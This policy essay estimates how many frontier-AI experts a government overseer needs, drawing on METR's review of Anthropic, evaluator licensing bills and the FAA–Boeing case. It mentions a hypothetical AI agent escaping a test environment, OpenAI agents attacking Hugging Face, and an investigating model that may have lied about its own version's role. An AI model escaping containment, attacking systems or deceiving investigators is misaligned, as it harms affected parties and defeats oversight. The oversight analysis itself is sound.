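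By November METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August report and seen some of the data behind it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated how much Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Brinsa, METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had called the speed-up roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.

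A skilled reader could have questioned the public figure but would have needed the private version to check it. So for this task, an overseer mostly needs good analysts and the right to see unredacted documents. It also needs a few experts who are up to date on frontier work to suggest what else the lab must have measured.

### Inspecting how a lab trains its models

An inspector who examines training inside a lab has to understand the lab's own records. METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best recent example. Anthropic showed METR measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. METR also saw how much computing power went into each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one (METR, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential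 RSI in 2027*). It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

This access changed what experts believed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The scores of public models fitted a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, but that explanation no longer worked once METR added the unreleased models. Greenblatt and the METR team had plenty of expertise but lacked the data.

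That supports the argument that access matters more than skill at training models, but METR is an imperfect test of it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and few government offices could assemble a team that knows as much about frontier models. METR also says that much of the internal evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An inspector who had never worked with such records would depend on the lab's staff to explain them.

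METR's investigation of Anthropic took only the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic could limit what METR examined. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

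The exercise also produced a small example of the revolving door. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

An official inspector with legal powers could have insisted on the check of computing power and privately reported the redacted evidence to a minister or a congressional committee. Those powers would probably have helped more than a few extra experts would have. Still, the case for matching the labs' expertise is strongest in inspecting training, and an overseer should probably have experts who are up to date with frontier AI lead that technical work.

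### Setting a threshold

A threshold is a measurement that triggers some duty, such as stronger security or a pause. Anthropic's policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises it as two conditions: the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other resources. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. She read the published assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

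Whether that is right depends heavily on how the rule is worded. METR's main estimate, based on benchmark scores, was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic was probably still below the threshold if the rule requires AI by itself to double the pace, but had more or less reached it if the rule requires the total to be about double, with AI as the main cause.

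The comparison period matters too. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate, which would be harder to double.

Lawyers and statisticians can find most of these problems before a rule takes effect. They can set the comparison period and decide who has to prove what if the confidence interval includes the threshold, as it did here. One or two experts with up-to-date knowledge of frontier AI should check that the labs can produce the chosen measurement and cannot easily manipulate it.

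### Deciding in an emergency

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a lab's test environment. The overseer has to find out which systems the agent can reach, whether the lab can shut it down and whether other labs' models have the same fault. Security engineers can do most of this, and they need experience responding to computer break-ins more than knowledge of how to train models. But the lab may claim that a new model is safe to leave running, or that stopping a training run would destroy evidence. Without staff who can challenge such a claim, an official would have to accept or overrule it without knowing whether it was true.

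The burden of proof matters most when time is short. In autumn 2001, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff suspected that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant might have dangerous cracks, and prepared an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although the law allowed it to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC had thousands of staff, including many nuclear engineers. Even with the best researchers in the world, an AI overseer could make the same mistake unless it decides in advance how much doubt is enough to stop a model.

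### How many frontier experts does this add up to?

METR's investigation of Anthropic is a starting point for estimating how many staff an overseer would need. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Inspecting five labs this way twice a year would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people working 44 weeks each. The other numbers below are rough judgements for an overseer with legal access to five labs.

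| Work | Frontier-current experts | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 4–6 | 50 evaluators and engineers |
| Safety reports | 2–3 | 10 analysts and subject specialists |
| Inspections of training | 6 | 15 inspectors, statisticians and security engineers |
| Thresholds | 1–2 | 8 lawyers, statisticians and economists |
| Emergencies | On call from the other teams | 6 duty officers |
| The overseer's own security | 0 | 15 security staff |
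| Enforcement | 0 | 20 lawyers and investigators |
| Total | 13–17 | 124 |

On these assumptions, about a tenth of the staff need up-to-date expertise in frontier AI. At $400,000 each, even 17 such people would cost only $6.8 million a year in salaries. Because their knowledge dates quickly, they might stay for about two years, and the overseer would have to find seven or eight new ones every year. It would also have to recruit them from several labs, because if they all came from one company and had to stay out of its affairs, none of them could lead the inspection of that company.

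The estimate depends most on the overseer's powers. AISI and the American testing centre can see a lab's training records only if the lab invites them to, so without an invitation each would need only 7 to 11 such experts. An overseer that had to approve every new model before release would need more, because it could not spread its inspections over the year.

Security clearance could shrink the pool of candidates further. According to AISI, Britain's highest level of vetting usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in the country. A researcher who moved to London from a Californian lab could test models at AISI but probably could not do work that needed this clearance.

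## Can outside evaluators or AI tools supply the missing expertise?

An overseer may not have to hire all 13 to 17 frontier experts itself, because it could also use private evaluators, which can set salaries as they like, and AI models, which can read thousands of pages overnight. The overseer still has to judge whether their work is any good.

### How licensed evaluation would work

The most detailed American plan is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is still before the House of Representatives. It would make each "very large" developer hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private evaluator with a federal licence. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Only a few companies would qualify.

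To get a licence, an evaluator submits a plan to the new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan describes the evaluator's tests and methods, how it will keep them current as labs change how they build models, and the technical qualifications of its staff. The under secretary must find that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An evaluator loses its licence if it stops being independent or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. It also loses the licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it.

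Once hired, the evaluator can see the developer's unredacted records and question its staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether the planned fixes are enough. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The attorney general can ask for the full report, and the public gets a summary and a redacted copy.

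The developer chooses the evaluator and presumably pays it. The bill bans fees that depend on the result for a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety rules, but it leaves the funding rules for licensed evaluators to the under secretary.

The evaluator's main question is whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This question is unusually broad and requires a partly political judgement, which a private firm would be the first to attempt.

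The bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would take the work. But this protection also gives evaluators less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence matters more.

The system would start slowly. The under secretary has 180 days to write the rules, developers have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator, and the first report could come six months later. Even if licensing took no time, the first report could take two years, long enough for some of the methods in the first plans to go out of date.

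### What private pay makes possible

Private evaluators are attractive mainly because no government pay scale applies to them. Suppose one employs 20 researchers at $600,000 each, 50% more than the highest special rate the US government now offers. With another 30% for benefits, they would cost $15.6 million a year, less than 0.1% of one quarter's revenue at Anthropic. Legislators would have little reason to object, because the salaries would not appear in any public budget. Unlike the US government's testing centre, an evaluator could also hire people who are not US citizens, though some of them might not be able to see classified material.

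According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment also has fewer conflicts of interest than a lab's own review and draws on a wider range of expertise and methods.

Well-paid evaluators would recruit from the same small pool of people as the overseer. An engineer who earned $250,000 at the overseer could more than double that salary by moving to an evaluator the overseer licenses. The evaluators would in turn lose people to frontier labs, because they could not offer shares in a lab. Licensing evaluators might therefore increase the total expertise outside the labs but leave the overseer with less.

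### Licences, registers and compulsory audits

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that labs could pay evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

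The draft would also make it harder to act on an evaluator's findings. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, so the government would need more experts of its own to build a case and defend it against the lab's experts.

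Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices to show what its earlier proposals might look like as law. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises his statement. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, which sets out the state laws the bill would override. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on lab security and on models that escape containment.

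There is a reasonable case for starting without licences. The field is young, few organisations can do the work, and a licence would create false confidence if the office issuing it could not judge those organisations. But these are reasons to build up the office before relying on its licences, and the Anthropic draft would prevent the department from tightening the rules later.

American states have tried different combinations:

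| Law or proposal | Must developers hire an evaluator? | Does the government vet evaluators? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the largest ones | Yes, through licences | Bill in Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | No, they register and certify themselves | Leaked draft |
| Illinois | Yes, every year | No | Law |
| California | No | Yes | Law |

Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois did not create a system for licensing the auditors, and that Virginia has only ordered a study of such a system. Both federal proposals would override the Illinois law.

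California's governor signed two laws on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying them. Developers do not have to use an IVO. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a standards commission and state safety standards, but legislators removed both in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removals but still thought a framework for a single state was premature.

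The Government Operations Agency must therefore decide whether to accept almost any auditor with a plausible CV or ask applicants to show past reports and sit a practical test. It must also decide whether an evaluator may advise a lab on safety and then assess the same lab. The agency mainly runs the state's administration and has little experience of frontier AI, so it will need to hire or borrow people with that experience before it can make these choices well. The legislature could later make assessments compulsory, as in Illinois. An expert told CIO Dive that the present system was a first step towards more required audits, and Singer and colleagues expect that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

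### Can a weak overseer license strong evaluators?

An overseer cannot simply check evaluators' applications against an agreed standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Two evaluators could submit equally polished plans, and perhaps only a reader with testing experience would see that one plan would miss most failures.

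The less skilled the overseer is at screening evaluators, the more likely it is to license a bad one. Suppose five applicants are incompetent or too eager to please. If the overseer spots each of them 90% of the time, the chance that at least one gets a licence is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it spots each one only 60% of the time, the chance rises to 92%. A single bad licensee can do a lot of damage when developers choose their own evaluators, because every developer could choose that one.

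Some remedies need few experts on the overseer's staff. The overseer could assign evaluators to labs and pay them from a levy, much as the PCAOB's support fee keeps audit firms from controlling their inspector's income. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order a further assessment to check whether it reproduces an earlier result. An overseer could also build a hidden fault into a model and see which applicants find it. One or two experts could design this test and use it for every applicant.

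Licensed professionals still make mistakes under a capable inspector: the PCAOB's estimated deficiency rate was about 40% in 2023. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected similar trouble, since the bill requires GAO to report every year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry.

### Would expert panels help?

The FRONTIER Act allows the under secretary to form panels of outside experts, each on one or more catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and withdrawing licences. Such panels are probably the best use of outside experts. A biologist who would never take a government job might spend a few days reading an evaluator's plan for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The question is narrow, and other biologists can fairly easily spot a wrong answer.

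The EU has gone further by allowing its 60-member scientific panel to issue a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU. An alert lets the Commission start using its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. But at least 80% of the panel must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, and The Next Web reports a limit of three members from any one country. That limit allows at most three Americans, although most of the leading labs are in the United States.

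Panels cannot replace permanent staff, because their members have other jobs. If 60 members each gave ten days a year, they would supply 600 working days, about as much as three full-time employees. Panel members also depend on someone inside the overseer to notice a problem, gather the evidence and ask them the right question. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for a lab, own shares in one or hope for a research grant from one, so panel members would need the same recusal rules as secondees.

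### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has relied for decades on engineers employed by aircraft makers to check parts of a design on its behalf. In 2005 it created a system that gives this authority to the company, which then picks the employees who exercise it. Boeing joined in 2009. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

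Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

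Official inquiries found that the FAA had not understood MCAS, the flight-control software it was certifying on Boeing's 737 MAX. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing's own staff. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who held delegated authority. During development Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

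An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing's documents never presented it as a complete system. Delegation had therefore left the FAA without the knowledge it needed to decide what it could safely delegate.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated staff who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. The House transportation committee found that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test, but none told the agency.

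More expertise inside the FAA would not have solved everything. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The inquiries also disagreed about delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and the FAA should keep it.

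Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020 it kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve each employee a company picks for this work and give those employees advisers within the agency. Managers who interfere with them face penalties. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react, which is where the reasoning about MCAS failed. Companies must also disclose more about safety-critical systems, and Congress authorised money for more engineers and software experts.

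The engineers who certified the MAX worked for Boeing, whereas an IVO would be a separate organisation, so the FRONTIER Act avoids the worst feature of the aviation system. In other ways an AI overseer would start from a weaker position, because the FAA had thousands of technical staff and decades of agreed safety standards when it failed to understand MCAS. The new under secretary would have neither, and would be licensing evaluators within months. The 2020 reforms suggest that the overseer should itself approve the individuals who do the assessments and check the most important assumptions before anyone else relies on them.

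### What AI tools can already do

AI models could take over some of the overseer's own work, especially tasks that involve a lot of material and have checkable answers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Specialists used to need years for this kind of proof, including 20 person-years for the core of one operating system.

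An overseer could use the same method on the software that guards a lab's models or monitors its AI agents, if the lab shared the code. The overseer would not have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step. However, a proof covers only a property that someone has stated precisely, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and nobody knows how to state what makes a frontier model safe with that precision.

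Automated testing is also well established. Evaluators use software to run large numbers of trials, such as the 1.8 million attempts described earlier to break the safeguards of 22 models. AI can write new variations of an attack, grade the answers and flag transcripts in which a model seems to have cheated. A tester can read a sample of those transcripts to see how often the grader is wrong. These tools let a small team do much more, but they mostly save the time of ordinary evaluators and engineers. The dozen or so frontier experts are harder to replace, because their job is to notice what a test has left out.

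Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) is a useful guide to that harder work because Epoch analyses AI companies much as an overseer would. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

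The scores were also hard to predict from ordinary benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. An overseer should therefore test a model on the overseer's own past cases before using it. These results will date quickly, and a model released a year later may do much better. For now, an overseer that replaced its analysts with AI would probably get reports that looked complete but missed important points.

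### When the company under review supplies the tool

The most capable models come from the companies the overseer supervises. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study about 1,200 agents and the more than 70,000 messages they exchanged. The investigation took six days, while one person reading a message a minute would have needed about 29 working weeks to read the messages alone.

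It also used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly what two engineers at the top of the General Schedule earn in a year, so a poorly funded overseer would have trouble paying for many such investigations. A company that provides the tools free can limit how much investigation it supports or end its support entirely.

A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied or given a misleading account. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so even a lab's model that isn't deceptive may judge related models too favorably.

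Using a rival lab's model would avoid some of this, but the rival has its own interest in the result, and the company under review might refuse to let its secrets pass through a competitor's computers. An open-weight model is safer in that respect, because the overseer can run it on its own machines and nobody can withdraw it. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by about four months, which is tolerable for sorting documents but a handicap for catching a newer model that is hiding something.

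The overseer could also give the same records to two models from different developers. If each missed 10% of the problems independently, both would miss only 1%. If similar training data had given them the same blind spots, both could miss up to 10%. To find out which is closer to the truth, the overseer's staff could plant known problems in old records and check which ones each model misses.
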